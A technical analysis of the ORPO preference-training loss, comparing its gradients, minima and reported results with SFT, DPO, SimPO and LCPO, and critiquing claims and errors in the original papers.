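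The loss allows this outcome but doesn't require it. If the model could adjust each answer's score separately, DPO would raise the chosen answer's score, lower the rejected one's by the same amount and leave the third unchanged. The chosen answer's probability would then rise from 0.3 towards 1. Real models use the same parameters for all answers, so lowering the rejected answer's score can also lower the scores of similar answers. In tests on coding models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, Yin and colleagues saw the log-probability of the chosen answer fall during DPO, even when SFT came first.

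Perhaps the strongest argument for a separate preference stage is that a model held to the dataset's answers has less room to improve on them. Where a better answer may exist that nobody has written down, such as a faster program, DPO after SFT can move probability onto it. On this view, if the chosen answer is already as good as possible, such as a program that passes every test, SFT is enough and DPO may do harm. But the DPO loss does not favour better unseen answers over worse ones. According to those who make this argument, the probability goes to the answer that the model already found most likely.

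ORPO rules out the middle row of the table because its loss there is higher than at the start. With a single pair, ORPO has the same minimum as SFT for any positive λ. When the chosen answer has a probability of 1, the NLL is zero. The odds of the chosen answer are then infinite and those of the rejected answer are zero, so the penalty, log(1 + 1/r), is also zero. No other distribution brings the NLL to zero. The same is true for longer answers, because P = 1 requires every token of the chosen answer to have a probability of 1, which leaves no probability for the first token at which the rejected answer differs.

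The penalty therefore changes the path of training. The next table shows the direction in which each loss's first update moves the answers' raw scores, which the model converts into probabilities.

| Loss | Chosen | Rejected | Never compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +0.70 | −0.20 | −0.50 |
| DPO (β = 1) | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| ORPO (λ = 0.1) | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.50 |

SFT pushes hardest against the most probable alternative, whether or not anyone rejected it. At λ = 0.1, ORPO's penalty increases the push against the rejected answer by about a quarter and barely changes the rest.

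The path matters because training stops long before the minimum, and because every update also affects other prompts. How the model answers a question about red wine depends on whether the updates along the way made it more likely to give direct advice than vague remarks, not on the minimum for the coffee-stain pair. A penalty on the vague answer could help with this.

ORPO and SFT have different minima when the preference labels conflict. If there are only two possible answers and people choose A over B in 70% of comparisons, SFT's minimum gives A a probability of 0.70. ORPO's preference penalty alone would be lowest at about 0.60, because the odds ratio here is the square of the probability ratio and so matches the 70% preference at a lower probability of A. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, the combined minimum is about 0.68, so the penalty makes the majority's answer slightly less likely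 than SFT alone would.

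## Whether the odds ratio behaves differently from a probability ratio

When a prompt has only two possible one-token answers, as in the 70% preference example, the odds ratio is the square of the probability ratio. Its logarithm is then exactly twice the log probability ratio, so a loss built on the probability ratio with a scaling factor of 2 would train the model just as ORPO's penalty does. The relation is less simple with longer answers and more options. Hong and colleagues argue that the difference matters in practice because a probability ratio, unlike the odds ratio, would push rejected answers down too far during SFT. Comparing the gradients of the two losses is a good way to check this.

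### The gradient of the penalty

The gradient of a loss, written with the symbol ∇, gives the change in the loss for a small change in each of the model's parameters. Finding the gradient of ORPO's penalty takes two steps.

Write r for the odds ratio and z for its logarithm. The penalty is −log σ(z), and its slope with respect to z is −δ, where

δ = 1 / (1 + r)

δ is 0.5 when the model gives both answers the same odds. It approaches 1 when the rejected answer has much higher odds, and 0 when the chosen answer does.

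The other step is from the odds back to the average likelihood. The log odds of an answer are log P − log(1 − P). If log P rises by a tiny amount, −log(1 − P) rises by P/(1 − P) times that amount, so the log odds rise by 1 + P/(1 − P) times it, which equals 1/(1 − P). Combining the two steps gives

∇L_OR = −δ · [ ∇log P(chosen) / (1 − P(chosen)) − ∇log P(rejected) / (1 − P(rejected)) ]

Gradient descent on the penalty pushes the chosen answer's log P up with a weight of δ/(1 − P(chosen)) and the rejected answer's log P down with a weight of δ/(1 − P(rejected)). On the same scale, the NLL pushes the chosen answer's log P up with a weight of 1.

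In the worked pair, with P at 0.40 and 0.30, the odds ratio is 1.556 and δ is 0.391. The weights are 0.391/0.6 = 0.652 for the chosen answer and 0.391/0.7 = 0.559 for the rejected one. Multiplying by λ = 0.1 reduces them to 0.065 and 0.056. The total upward push on the chosen answer is 1.065, about nineteen times the downward push on the rejected one.

The ORPO preprint omits the leading minus sign from the gradient because the derivation in its appendix starts from log σ instead of −log σ. Training with the printed formula would lower the chosen answer's probability. The error should not have affected the experiments, because training libraries compute the gradient from the loss itself.

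Dividing by 1 − P amplifies the gradient more when P is high, since 1/(1 − P) is 1.1 at P = 0.1 and 10 at P = 0.9. Hong and colleagues write that it amplifies the gradient when P is low, though their next sentence, which says the model adapts to the chosen answers faster as their likelihood increases, fits the formula. The error matters because they use this factor to help explain why Llama-2 learned quickly from limited data under ORPO. Early in training, when P is low, the factor adds very little. If both answers have P = 0.05, the penalty's weight on the chosen answer is 0.53. At λ = 0.2, their value for Llama-2, that adds only about a tenth to the NLL's gradient.

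### What happens at the extremes

If the chosen answer becomes almost certain while the rejected one stays at P = 0.30, the push on the rejected answer fades, reaching 0.006 when P(chosen) is 0.99. The push on the chosen answer instead approaches the rejected answer's odds, here 0.43, because δ shrinks at the same rate as 1/(1 − P(chosen)) grows. Setting λ = 0.1 scales this to 0.043, compared with 1 from the NLL.

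The rejected answer's weight grows without bound as its probability approaches 1. With the chosen answer at 0.40, the weight is 9.3 when P(rejected) is 0.90 and 99 when it is 0.99. Even multiplied by a λ of 0.1, the second weight is about ten times the NLL's. This could happen with a rejected answer that repeats one sentence over and over, since language models give repeated text a high probability, and a large weight would be useful there.

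P can also be high for both answers when they are nearly identical. Meng and colleagues discuss mathematical preference pairs in which changing one token, as from 2 + 2 = 4 to 2 + 2 = 5, flips the label. Suppose two solutions share their first 99 tokens, each with probability 0.95, and the last token has probability 0.99 in the right solution and 0.001 in the wrong one. The model almost never writes the wrong solution, yet the average likelihoods are 0.95 and 0.89, because one unlikely token barely moves an average over 100. ORPO's weights are then 5.9 for the chosen answer and 2.6 for the rejected one. The penalty is no longer minor for such pairs, since even at λ = 0.1 it adds more than half as much push on the chosen answer as the NLL.

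### The probability ratio and SimPO

A loss on the probability ratio has the same shape as ORPO's penalty, usually with a scaling factor β:

L_PR = −log σ( β · [ log P(chosen) − log P(rejected) ] )

∇L_PR = −β · δ_PR · [ ∇log P(chosen) − ∇log P(rejected) ], with δ_PR = 1 / (1 + (P(chosen)/P(rejected))^β)

With a probability ratio, the loss has no factors of 1/(1 − P), so it always pushes the two answers with equal weight, never more than β. In the near-identical solutions above, the weight at β = 1 is 0.48 for both. The pushes on the 99 shared tokens cancel, and only the last token receives any training signal. With the odds ratio they don't cancel, because the answer with the higher P gets the larger weight. The penalty therefore also makes the shared tokens more probable if the model ranks the pair correctly, and less probable if it ranks the pair wrongly.

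SimPO, the method of Meng and colleagues, is a probability-ratio loss with one addition:

L_SimPO = −log σ( β · [ log P(chosen) − log P(rejected) ] − γ )

SimPO defines log P as the summed log-probability divided by the number of tokens, the same average that ORPO uses. The margin γ is the target lead of the chosen answer over the rejected one. In the main experiments, β was 2.0 or 2.5, and γ ranged from 0.3 to 1.6 depending on the model. SimPO has no reference model and no NLL term.

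ORPO's penalty is exactly SimPO's loss with β = 1 and a γ that changes from pair to pair:

γ = log[ (1 − P(chosen)) / (1 − P(rejected)) ]

The margin for the worked pair is −0.154. A negative margin makes the loss easier to satisfy, so ORPO's penalty is slightly weaker once the model ranks a pair correctly and stricter when it ranks the rejected answer higher. SimPO with γ = 1.6 applies the same large margin to every pair.

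When the two answers have similar likelihoods, both near P, the log odds ratio is close to the log probability ratio multiplied by 1/(1 − P). The odds ratio then behaves like a probability ratio whose β rises as the model becomes more confident, from 1.25 at P = 0.2 to 2 at P = 0.5 and 10 at P = 0.9.

### The argument from random draws

Hong and colleagues defend the odds ratio with a small simulation. They draw 50,000 pairs of numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and treat each pair as the probabilities of two answers. They then compare the distribution of the log odds ratio with that of the log probability ratio multiplied by β, for β of 0.2 and 1.0. The log odds ratio spreads more widely. They conclude that a probability ratio needs a larger gap between the answers to lower the loss, so training with it would suppress the rejected answers too much.

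If a probability is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, its logarithm has a variance of exactly 1 and its log odds have a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. Subtracting two independent values of either quantity doubles the variance, so the standard deviation is 1.41 for the log probability ratio and 2.57 for the log odds ratio. Multiplying the log probability ratio by 1.81 makes the two standard deviations equal.

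So a scaling factor can remove the whole difference in spread between the two ratios, but it can't make them equal on every pair. The best-fitting factor, about 1.64, accounts for 82% of the variance in the log odds ratio. The other 18% comes from the curvature of 1/(1 − P), mostly in pairs where one answer has a probability near 1.

The values of β in the simulation also make the probability ratio look narrower than it is in practice. A β of 0.2 suits summed log-probabilities, as in DPO, where the difference between two answers can be in the tens. For averaged log-probabilities, Meng and colleagues found that β between 2.0 and 2.5 worked. Those values give the probability ratio a standard deviation of 2.8 to 3.5, which is larger than that of the odds ratio. By the logic of the simulation, SimPO would then be gentler on rejected answers than ORPO.

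Uniformly sampled probabilities also vary more than those that occur in training. The two answers in a pair often have similar average likelihoods, and values near 1 are uncommon for free text. For P between 0.2 and 0.5, a constant β of 1.5 is within 25% of the odds ratio's effective scaling.

### The ablation

Hong and colleagues provide more direct evidence by training a model on UltraFeedback with the probability ratio in place of the odds ratio, keeping the other hyperparameters the same. With the probability ratio, the rejected answers' log-probabilities quickly fell below −4, which corresponds to an average likelihood of 0.018. With the odds ratio, they fell that far only after the model had started to overfit.

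The gradients give some idea of how the losses will behave. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the rejected answer down, before scaling by λ, when the chosen answer's P is 0.40.

| P(rejected) | Odds ratio | Probability ratio, β = 0.2 | β = 1 | β = 1.81 | SimPO, β = 2, γ = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.73 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.22 | 1.84 |
| 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 1.66 |
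| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 1.47 |
| 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.070 | 0.044 | 0.007 | 0.021 |

At β = 1 and P(chosen) = 0.4, the odds ratio pushes the rejected answer down harder than the probability ratio does until P(rejected) falls to about 0.19. Below that, the probability ratio pushes harder. For very unlikely rejected answers, the odds ratio's push is 1 − P(chosen) times the probability ratio's, or 0.6 times here. If rejected answers settle where this push balances the upward pull they get from SFT on the chosen ones, the probability ratio would leave their log-probability lower by about 0.5, and by 1.2 once P(chosen) has reached 0.7. The gradient therefore predicts a difference in the direction that Hong and colleagues observed.

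But the difference depends heavily on β. At β = 0.2, the probability ratio's push weakens slowly as the rejected answer becomes less likely, and at a log-probability of −4 it still has 70% of the strength it had when the two answers were equally likely. At β = 1.81, it fades faster than the odds ratio's. The ablation appendix gives no value for β. It reports only log-probabilities and doesn't score the quality of the two models' answers, so it doesn't establish that the model trained with the probability ratio was worse.

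The speed of the fall is also hard to explain if the probability-ratio run used averaged log-probabilities and a β of 1 or less, because its push would then start out weaker than the odds ratio's. One possible explanation is that the run used summed log-probabilities, as DPO does, which would have made its penalty many times stronger.

### Averages and sums

When P is computed from summed log-probabilities, 1 − P is practically 1, so the odds ratio nearly equals the probability ratio and the factors 1/(1 − P) drop out of the gradient. Any effect of the odds ratio in ORPO therefore depends on averaging log-probabilities over tokens.

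Averaging also keeps the penalty in proportion to the NLL. If the longer of the earlier 200- and 100-token answers is the chosen one, the model ranks the pair correctly on averages, at 0.37 against 0.30, and the penalty's weight on each answer is below 1. The NLL spreads its weight of 1 over the chosen answer's 200 tokens, or 0.005 per token, and the penalty likewise spreads its weight over each answer's tokens. On sums, the model appears to rank the pair wrongly by a huge margin, so δ is 1 and every token in both answers gets the full weight. At λ = 0.1, that is 0.1 per token, twenty times the NLL's per-token weight.

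Like ORPO, SimPO averages log-probabilities over an answer's length, and ablations by Meng and colleagues show how much this can matter. For their Mistral model trained from an SFT checkpoint, removing the division by length cut the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 21.5% to 11.9%, while setting γ to zero cut it to 16.8%. The rank correlation between an answer's average log-probability and its length was 0.82 without the division and 0.34 with it. No experiment of similar size compares an odds ratio with a well-tuned probability ratio when both use averages.

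### The odds ratio without the NLL

There is a neat algebraic reason to pair the odds ratio with SFT. Since σ undoes the log odds, σ(log odds) = P, and the NLL of the chosen answer can be written as −log σ(log odds(chosen)). ORPO's whole loss is then

L_ORPO = −log σ( log odds(chosen) ) − λ · log σ( log odds(chosen) − log odds(rejected) )

Both terms of ORPO's loss apply the same function to log odds. The NLL compares the chosen answer's odds with 1, and the penalty compares them with the rejected answer's odds. This makes the loss tidy, but it doesn't show that the odds ratio trains better models than a probability ratio would.

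A different team, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), started from the same identity in *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization* and dropped the NLL term. They designed the resulting loss, length controlled preference optimization (LCPO), to make reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, use fewer tokens. They sampled 16 answers to each of a set of mathematics questions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and kept the questions the model always got right. For each question, they used the shortest answer as the chosen one and the longest as the rejected one. They then trained the model with each of several losses, for 50 steps on about 400 of these pairs, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

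| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 4,223 |
| SFT | 91.0% | 3,844 |
| SimPO | 91.8% | 3,750 |
| ORPO | 91.2% | 3,137 |
| DPO | 92.0% | 2,823 |
| LCPO | 91.4% | 2,033 |

LCPO cut the length by 52% and ORPO by 26%. The paper attributes the difference to the NLL, which increasingly dominates ORPO's loss as the chosen answer becomes more probable. This is consistent with the penalty's gradient, which puts almost no weight on the rejected answer once P(chosen) is near 1, and a weight on the chosen one of only λ times the rejected answer's odds.

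The experiment is weak evidence that the odds ratio works better than the probability ratio. LCPO, which uses the odds ratio, did better than SimPO, which uses the probability ratio, and both methods use averages and lack an NLL term. But SimPO's learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷, a tenth of LCPO's, and over only 50 steps that could account for most of the gap. SimPO also had a margin of 0.5. The experiment does give good evidence that the NLL term weakens the preference signal.

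### Whether ORPO and SimPO are the same method

In *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, Gaikwad (2025) claims that ORPO and SimPO are algebraically equivalent. The paper's algorithm, Opal, rewrites a preference loss in a standard form, where the loss is an increasing or decreasing function of the margin between two answers' scores, possibly with a weight for each prompt. Opal shifts the scores so that they average zero and computes a hash, a short code that identifies the form. Ten methods, including DPO, share one hash, and ORPO and SimPO share another. Gaikwad derives the equivalence of DPO and SPPO step by step but gives no derivation for ORPO and SimPO.

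The claim is easy to check by comparing SimPO's score, β · log P, with ORPO's, the log odds. Suppose a prompt has three answers with average likelihoods of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1.

| Comparison | Log odds ratio | Log probability ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 against 0.5 | 2.20 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 against 0.1 | 2.20 | 1.61 |

For ORPO the two gaps are equal, whereas for SimPO the lower gap is nearly three times the other. No value of β can make the two methods agree, because the same β multiplies both gaps. A strictly increasing function of the margin cannot either, because it would have to map two different numbers to the same one. Under the paper's theorem, two methods are equivalent only if their standard forms match, so ORPO and SimPO are not equivalent.

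Both scores rise with P, so they rank any set of answers in the same order. Gaikwad defines equivalence in terms of identical preference orderings, but the proof then infers identical scores from identical orderings. The three answers are a counterexample to that step. If the same ordering were enough for equivalence, P itself or its square would also be equivalent to SimPO's score.

ORPO's penalty and SimPO's loss push each answer in the same direction, but they can push a parameter that influences both answers in opposite directions. This conflicts with Gaikwad's statement that the gradients of equivalent losses can differ in size but always have the same sign, so the losses have the same stationary points (the settings where training stops). In the worked pair, suppose a small increase in such a parameter raises the chosen answer's log P by 1.0 units and the rejected answer's by 1.1. SimPO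 weights the two effects equally, and since 1.0 − 1.1 is negative, it lowers the parameter. ORPO's penalty divides them by 0.6 and 0.7, and since 1.67 − 1.57 is positive, it raises the parameter.

The comparison also leaves out the NLL, which does not fit the standard form because it is not a margin between two answers. When λ is small, the NLL makes up most of ORPO's loss and keeps the minimum at the chosen answer. SimPO's loss, like DPO's, can reach zero even when most of the probability is on an answer outside the compared pair.

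Gaikwad advises choosing between equivalent methods by numerical stability and ease of implementation. A developer who followed that advice here might run SimPO directly on a pretrained model, as one can with ORPO, but SimPO lacks ORPO's supervised term, which teaches the model to answer prompts.

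## How the weight of the penalty changes what the model learns

The weight λ sets how much ORPO's training emphasizes telling good answers from bad ones relative to reproducing the good ones. Hong and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback at three values of λ: 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. They tracked the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers during training, then compared the MT-Bench results of the models trained at 0.1 and 1.0.

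### Log-probabilities at three weights

The table shows how the two log-probabilities moved. Its second column gives the penalty's share of the total loss in the worked example, where P is 0.40 for the chosen answer and 0.30 for the rejected one.

| λ | Penalty's share of the loss, worked pair | Chosen answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | rise | do not fall |
| 0.5 | 21% | rise | fall |
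| 1.0 | 35% | fall | fall further |

At λ = 0.1, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers stay close together throughout training, much as they did in the SFT pilot on OPT-350M, which had no penalty on rejected answers. Hong and colleagues explain that the model reduces the penalty by making the chosen answers more probable, without lowering the probability of the rejected ones. This fits the gradients in the worked pair, where the upward push on the chosen answer is nineteen times the downward push on the rejected one at λ = 0.1, but only three times at λ = 1.0. As in the pilot, training on the chosen answer probably also raises the probability of the rejected one, here by about as much as the weak penalty lowers it.

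The result at λ = 1.0 is odder, because neither term of the loss pushes the chosen answer's probability down. It most likely fell because the chosen and rejected answers are similar and depend on the same parameters, so an update that makes rejected answers less probable also changes the probability of the chosen ones. Yin and colleagues saw the same effect in DPO. For a single pair, ORPO's loss is lowest when the model always gives the chosen answer, whatever the value of λ, yet here training moved the model away from that answer. Both answers lost probability, which must have gone to other text. Alfano and colleagues see it as an advantage of ORPO that the NLL keeps the model near the answers in the dataset, but this may hold only when λ is fairly small.

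A weight of 1.0 doesn't always have this effect. Hong and colleagues also used λ = 1.0 when they repeated their pilot with the full ORPO loss, and the probability of the chosen answers rose about as much as under SFT alone. That run used a much smaller model and HH-RLHF instead of UltraFeedback, and either could explain the difference. The small model probably had more to gain from the NLL.

 

TRL users can watch for this drop in the training logs. With beta fixed, rewards/chosen is proportional to the average log-probability of the chosen answers, so a steady decline means the model is becoming less likely to write the answers people preferred, even if the reward margin is growing.

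### Effects on MT-Bench

The model trained at λ = 1.0 did worse than the one trained at 0.1 on extraction, maths and reasoning, where questions usually have a definite answer. It did better on STEM, humanities and roleplay, where questions are more open-ended. Hong and colleagues infer that a wide margin between chosen and rejected answers makes the model adapt too closely to the chosen answers in the training data, which raises the judge's scores for its open-ended writing but worsens its answers to questions with one right solution.

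That explanation doesn't fit the traces well. A model that had adapted too closely to the chosen answers should assign them higher probability, but at λ = 1.0 their log-probability fell. It seems at least as plausible that the penalty itself did the damage. When two maths solutions share most of their steps and the model ranks the pair wrongly, the penalty can make the shared steps less probable too. A larger λ strengthens this effect.

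The choice of judge may also partly explain the gain on open-ended questions. GPT-4 grades MT-Bench and also supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback, so a heavier penalty trains the model more strongly toward GPT-4's preferences. Each category has only ten questions, and the comparison leaves out λ = 0.5, the only setting where the chosen answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The results are decent evidence that λ changes what a model is good at, but they only weakly indicate which value is best.

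### The weights behind the reported models

Hong and colleagues used λ = 0.25 for Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, 0.2 for Llama-2 7B and 0.1 for Mistral 7B. The checkpoints KAIST AI listed in the method's official repository in April 2024 are all based on Mistral. KAIST AI had not yet published the general guideline for training with ORPO that it had promised there.

All three weights are small, which fits the claim that a "minor penalty" is sufficient. But at 0.1, the weight used for the Mistral models, the penalty didn't lower the probability of rejected answers at all. The clearest evidence that ORPO can lower it comes from runs at 0.5 and 1.0, while the benchmark scores come from models trained at 0.25 or less. Hong's post, *Reference-free Monolitic Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO)*, describes the effect as stronger adaptation to the chosen answers with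 a minor penalty on the rejected ones. The first half of that description fits the results at 0.1 better than the second.

The weight test also has no run at λ = 0, which would be plain SFT on UltraFeedback's chosen answers. Without that run, we can't tell how much of the Mistral models' quality comes from the penalty rather than from training on good answers. The test didn't include weights below 0.1, so a smaller weight might have done as well. Hong and colleagues warn that a smaller λ is not always better and that the choice depends on the need and the model. Among the three models with reported weights, those with higher AlpacaEval scores after ORPO used smaller weights, but three models are too few to establish a rule.

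Other developers have mostly stayed with 0.1. *Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) chose it after a hyperparameter search, for ORPO runs that started from SFT models. SWIFT's *Best Practices for ORPO Algorithm*, a guide to a training toolkit, uses 0.1 as the default and applies ORPO to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is already instruction-tuned. The Mistral test is weak evidence about such cases, because a model that can already answer prompts has less to learn from the NLL.

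An experiment with DPO suggests that the best weight might depend on the model's starting point. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) adds an SFT loss on the chosen answers to the DPO loss, so here λ is the weight of the supervised term. Of the five values tried, from 0.01 to 0.5, 0.03 scored best on AlpacaEval 2.0. At 0.5 the two terms were about equal in size at the start of training, so at 0.03 the supervised term was roughly 6% of the DPO loss. In ORPO's worked pair at λ = 0.1, the preference term makes up about 5% of the loss. DPO normally starts from a model that has been through SFT, whereas ORPO normally starts from a raw one, and in each case a small amount of the other kind of training seems to be enough. The comparison is approximate, because the sizes of two losses are only a rough guide to their gradients.

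### Diversity of the answers

Preference training can make a model's answers more uniform. To compare ORPO and DPO on this, Hong and colleagues sampled five answers to each of 160 AlpacaEval prompts from Phi-2 and Llama-2 models trained with each method. They used a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. They then used Google's Gemini Pro to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as the texts differ more.

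Per-input similarity is the average similarity of the ten pairs formed by five answers to the same prompt, averaged over the prompts. Across-input similarity is the average similarity of all 12,720 pairs formed by the first answers to the 160 prompts. For both measures, higher numbers mean less diversity.

| Model | Same prompt | Different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, SFT then DPO | 0.8012 | 0.6019 |
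| Phi-2, ORPO | 0.8909 | 0.5173 |
| Llama-2, SFT then DPO | 0.8889 | 0.5658 |
| Llama-2, ORPO | 0.9008 | 0.5091 |

Hong and colleagues call this lexical diversity, but embeddings mostly capture meaning, so two paraphrases that share hardly any words would still count as nearly identical. Their printed formula also mistakenly divides the sum by a number four times too large. It could never give a score above 0.25, so the reported figures must be plain averages.

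ORPO's answers to the same prompt were more alike than DPO's, and its answers to different prompts were less alike. Hong and colleagues conclude that ORPO concentrates probability on the desired tokens and that its answers are more specific to the instruction. The second finding is easier to see as an improvement, since answers to unrelated questions ought to differ. Similar answers to the same prompt are a problem when a user wants ten story ideas, but not when they ask for a boiling point.

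The comparison with DPO is less certain than its four-decimal precision implies. For Llama-2, the difference on the same prompt is only 0.012, and the paper gives no margin of error. Hong and colleagues also report that their Llama-2 model trained with SFT and DPO produced outputs that AlpacaEval could not score, and such a model can give varied answers simply because it drifts off topic.

These models used λ = 0.25 and 0.2, and Hong and colleagues didn't measure diversity at any other weight or after SFT alone, so we can't tell from the table whether the penalty or the NLL made the answers more alike. *GDPO* (2024), which proposes a training method meant to produce more varied answers, does include SFT. On its embedding-based score, where higher means more diverse, SFT reached 54.6 with answers averaging 75 tokens, ORPO 52.6 with 80 tokens, and DPO 35.3 with 176 tokens. ORPO stayed close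 to SFT in both diversity and length, as expected if its penalty is weak. But ORPO was also far more diverse than DPO, the reverse of the same-prompt result for Phi-2. The diversity of a DPO model's answers probably depends a good deal on β and the length of training, and neither comparison explored those.

### Strong penalties for reasoning

For some tasks, the contrast between two answers is more useful for training than the chosen answer itself. In Hong, Liu and colleagues' work on shortening chains of thought, the chosen and rejected answers both came from the model being trained, so the model had little new to learn from the NLL. They found that ORPO came close to the length reduction of their own loss, LCPO, at λ = 10, a hundred times the usual default. Even then, LCPO produced more varied answers, scoring higher on all four of their diversity measures across 16 answers to each MATH-500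 problem.

Singh, Vaddina and Birru (2025), in *ORPO-Distill*, used a strong penalty for knowledge distillation, in which a small student model learns from the outputs of a larger teacher. They set λ = 1 to cut off incorrect lines of reasoning, citing Hong and colleagues' view that a value of this size suits strong adaptation. But Hong and colleagues' ablation had also found that λ = 1.0 hurt maths and reasoning, so the choice was riskier than it sounds.

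The teacher was InternLM 2.5 7B-Chat, and the students were TinyLlama 1.1B-Instruct and InternLM 2.5 1.8B-Chat. For each multiple-choice or maths question, Singh and colleagues sampled eight reasoning traces from the teacher and eight from the student. Teacher traces with right answers became the chosen responses, and student traces with wrong answers became the rejected ones. To keep the traces varied, they sampled at temperature 0.8 and discarded any that overlapped too heavily with another.

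They also varied where the rejected traces came from during the five epochs of training. In the off-policy version, all of them came from the student as it was before training. The on-policy version sampled new ones from the latest checkpoint after every epoch, and the mixed version drew equally from both sources. The table gives the average accuracy over five question sets covering medicine, science, general knowledge and school mathematics.

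| Training | TinyLlama 1.1B | InternLM 1.8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 39.1% |
| SFT, one teacher trace per question | 34.3% | 44.3% |
| SFT, diverse teacher traces | 37.6% | 48.7% |
| ORPO, off-policy | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| ORPO, on-policy | 39.0% | 50.5% |
| ORPO, mixed | 43.2% | 55.8% |

The teacher averaged 59.6%. SFT on diverse traces uses the same NLL on the same kind of teacher answers, so it serves as the λ = 0 run that the Mistral test lacked. Adding the penalty with fixed rejected traces raised accuracy by 3.8 points for TinyLlama and 5.3 for InternLM. Both students improved on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The only drop was on OpenBookQA, where InternLM fell from 54.5% to 53.2%.

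Singh and colleagues think on-policy training did worse because the student's later mistakes come closer to correct reasoning and vary less, which leaves less to contrast.

The source of the rejected traces mattered more than the presence of a penalty. On the medical questions, the InternLM student reached 40.6% with SFT on diverse traces, 41.7% with a strong penalty on the teacher's rejected traces, and 49.3% with the same penalty on its own rejected traces. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the figures were 42.2%, 45.9% and 56.5%.

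The difference in rejected answers probably explains part of the conflict with the MT-Bench result. UltraFeedback's rejected answers come from other models and are often merely less good, so a heavy penalty lowers the probability of much acceptable text. In ORPO-Distill, every rejected trace ends in a wrong answer that the student gave. Singh and colleagues tried no other value of λ, so their results show that a weight of 1 can work in this setting, but not that 0.1 would have done worse. Both students had also already been instruction-tuned, so the penalty never competed with learning how to answer.

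## The authors' own comparison with supervised training followed by DPO

Hong and colleagues compared ORPO with SFT followed by DPO on three small OPT models, Phi-2 and Llama-2 7B. They also trained Mistral 7B with ORPO, but compared it with Zephyr, which another team had built with more data. The OPT runs are the best controlled, because every method started from the same models and used the same preference data.

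### Win rates on the OPT models

The three OPT models have 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. For the two-stage baseline, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the chosen answers for one epoch, then ran DPO on the pairs for three epochs with β = 0.1. Another baseline replaced DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. ORPO started directly from the pretrained models. They ran all of these experiments separately on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback.

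The authors trained a reward model, also based on OPT-1.3B, on each dataset for one epoch to act as the judge. They sampled answers to the test prompts at a temperature of 1.0. The table shows ORPO's win rates, averaged over three rounds.

| Dataset | Model | ORPO against SFT | Against SFT + DPO | Against SFT + PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | OPT-125M | 84.0% | 41.7% | 66.1% |
| HH-RLHF | OPT-350M | 82.7% | 49.4% | 79.4% |
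| HH-RLHF | OPT-1.3B | 78.0% | 70.9% | 65.9% |
| UltraFeedback | OPT-125M | 73.2% | 48.8% | 71.4% |
| UltraFeedback | OPT-350M | 80.5% | 50.5% | 85.8% |
| UltraFeedback | OPT-1.3B | 69.4% | 57.8% | 65.7% |

ORPO easily beat plain SFT at every size. It also beat PPO at every size, but PPO was at a disadvantage because its training rewards came from a smaller reward model, based on OPT-350M, than the one used to score its answers. Hong and colleagues attribute PPO's low scores to this mismatch and to its known instability.

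The result against DPO depends on model size. On HH-RLHF, DPO won 58% of the comparisons at 125M, the two methods were about level at 350M, and ORPO won 71% at 1.3B. The shift on UltraFeedback was in the same direction but smaller. The standard deviations over the three rounds are below 0.8 points for the comparisons with DPO, so variation in the sampled answers doesn't explain ORPO's lead at 1.3B. However, the rounds seem to be repeated samples from the same trained models, in which case the deviations don't measure how much the result would change if the models were retrained.

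The judge was trained on the same dataset of pairs as the ORPO and DPO models it compared, so the overlap doesn't obviously favour ORPO over DPO.

Hong and colleagues report λ for Phi-2, Llama-2 and Mistral but not for the OPT models in this comparison. They set λ to 1.0 when they tracked the log-probabilities of OPT-350M. If they used the same value here, the win rates support a fairly heavy penalty, not the "minor" one they recommend.

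### Why the lead over DPO grew with size

Hong and colleagues report that ORPO's win rate over DPO rises with model size, and they present the Phi-2 results as a continuation of that trend. However, ORPO's win rate over SFT was lower at 1.3B than at 125M on both datasets. If ORPO got better as models got bigger, which would be a strong argument for it, I would expect that win rate to rise as well.

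The other possibility is that DPO got worse. The preprint doesn't give DPO's win rate over SFT, but one can estimate it by assuming that the judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The log odds of wins can then be added and subtracted:

log odds(DPO beats SFT) = log odds(ORPO beats SFT) − log odds(ORPO beats DPO)

For OPT-125M on HH-RLHF, the log odds of ORPO beating SFT are log(84.0/16.0) = 1.66, and the log odds of ORPO beating DPO are log(41.7/58.3) = −0.34. The difference is 2.00, which corresponds to a win rate of 88% for DPO over SFT. The same calculation for the other models gives these estimates.

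| Model | DPO against SFT, HH-RLHF | DPO against SFT, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 88% | 74% |
| OPT-350M | 83% | 80% |
| OPT-1.3B | 59% | 62% |

The estimates are rough, since real judgements may not fit the model exactly, but the drop at 1.3B is large on both datasets. DPO improved the two smaller models a great deal and the largest one only a little. ORPO's advantage over SFT also shrank, but by much less. So ORPO's lead over DPO seems to have grown mostly because DPO improved the largest model less.

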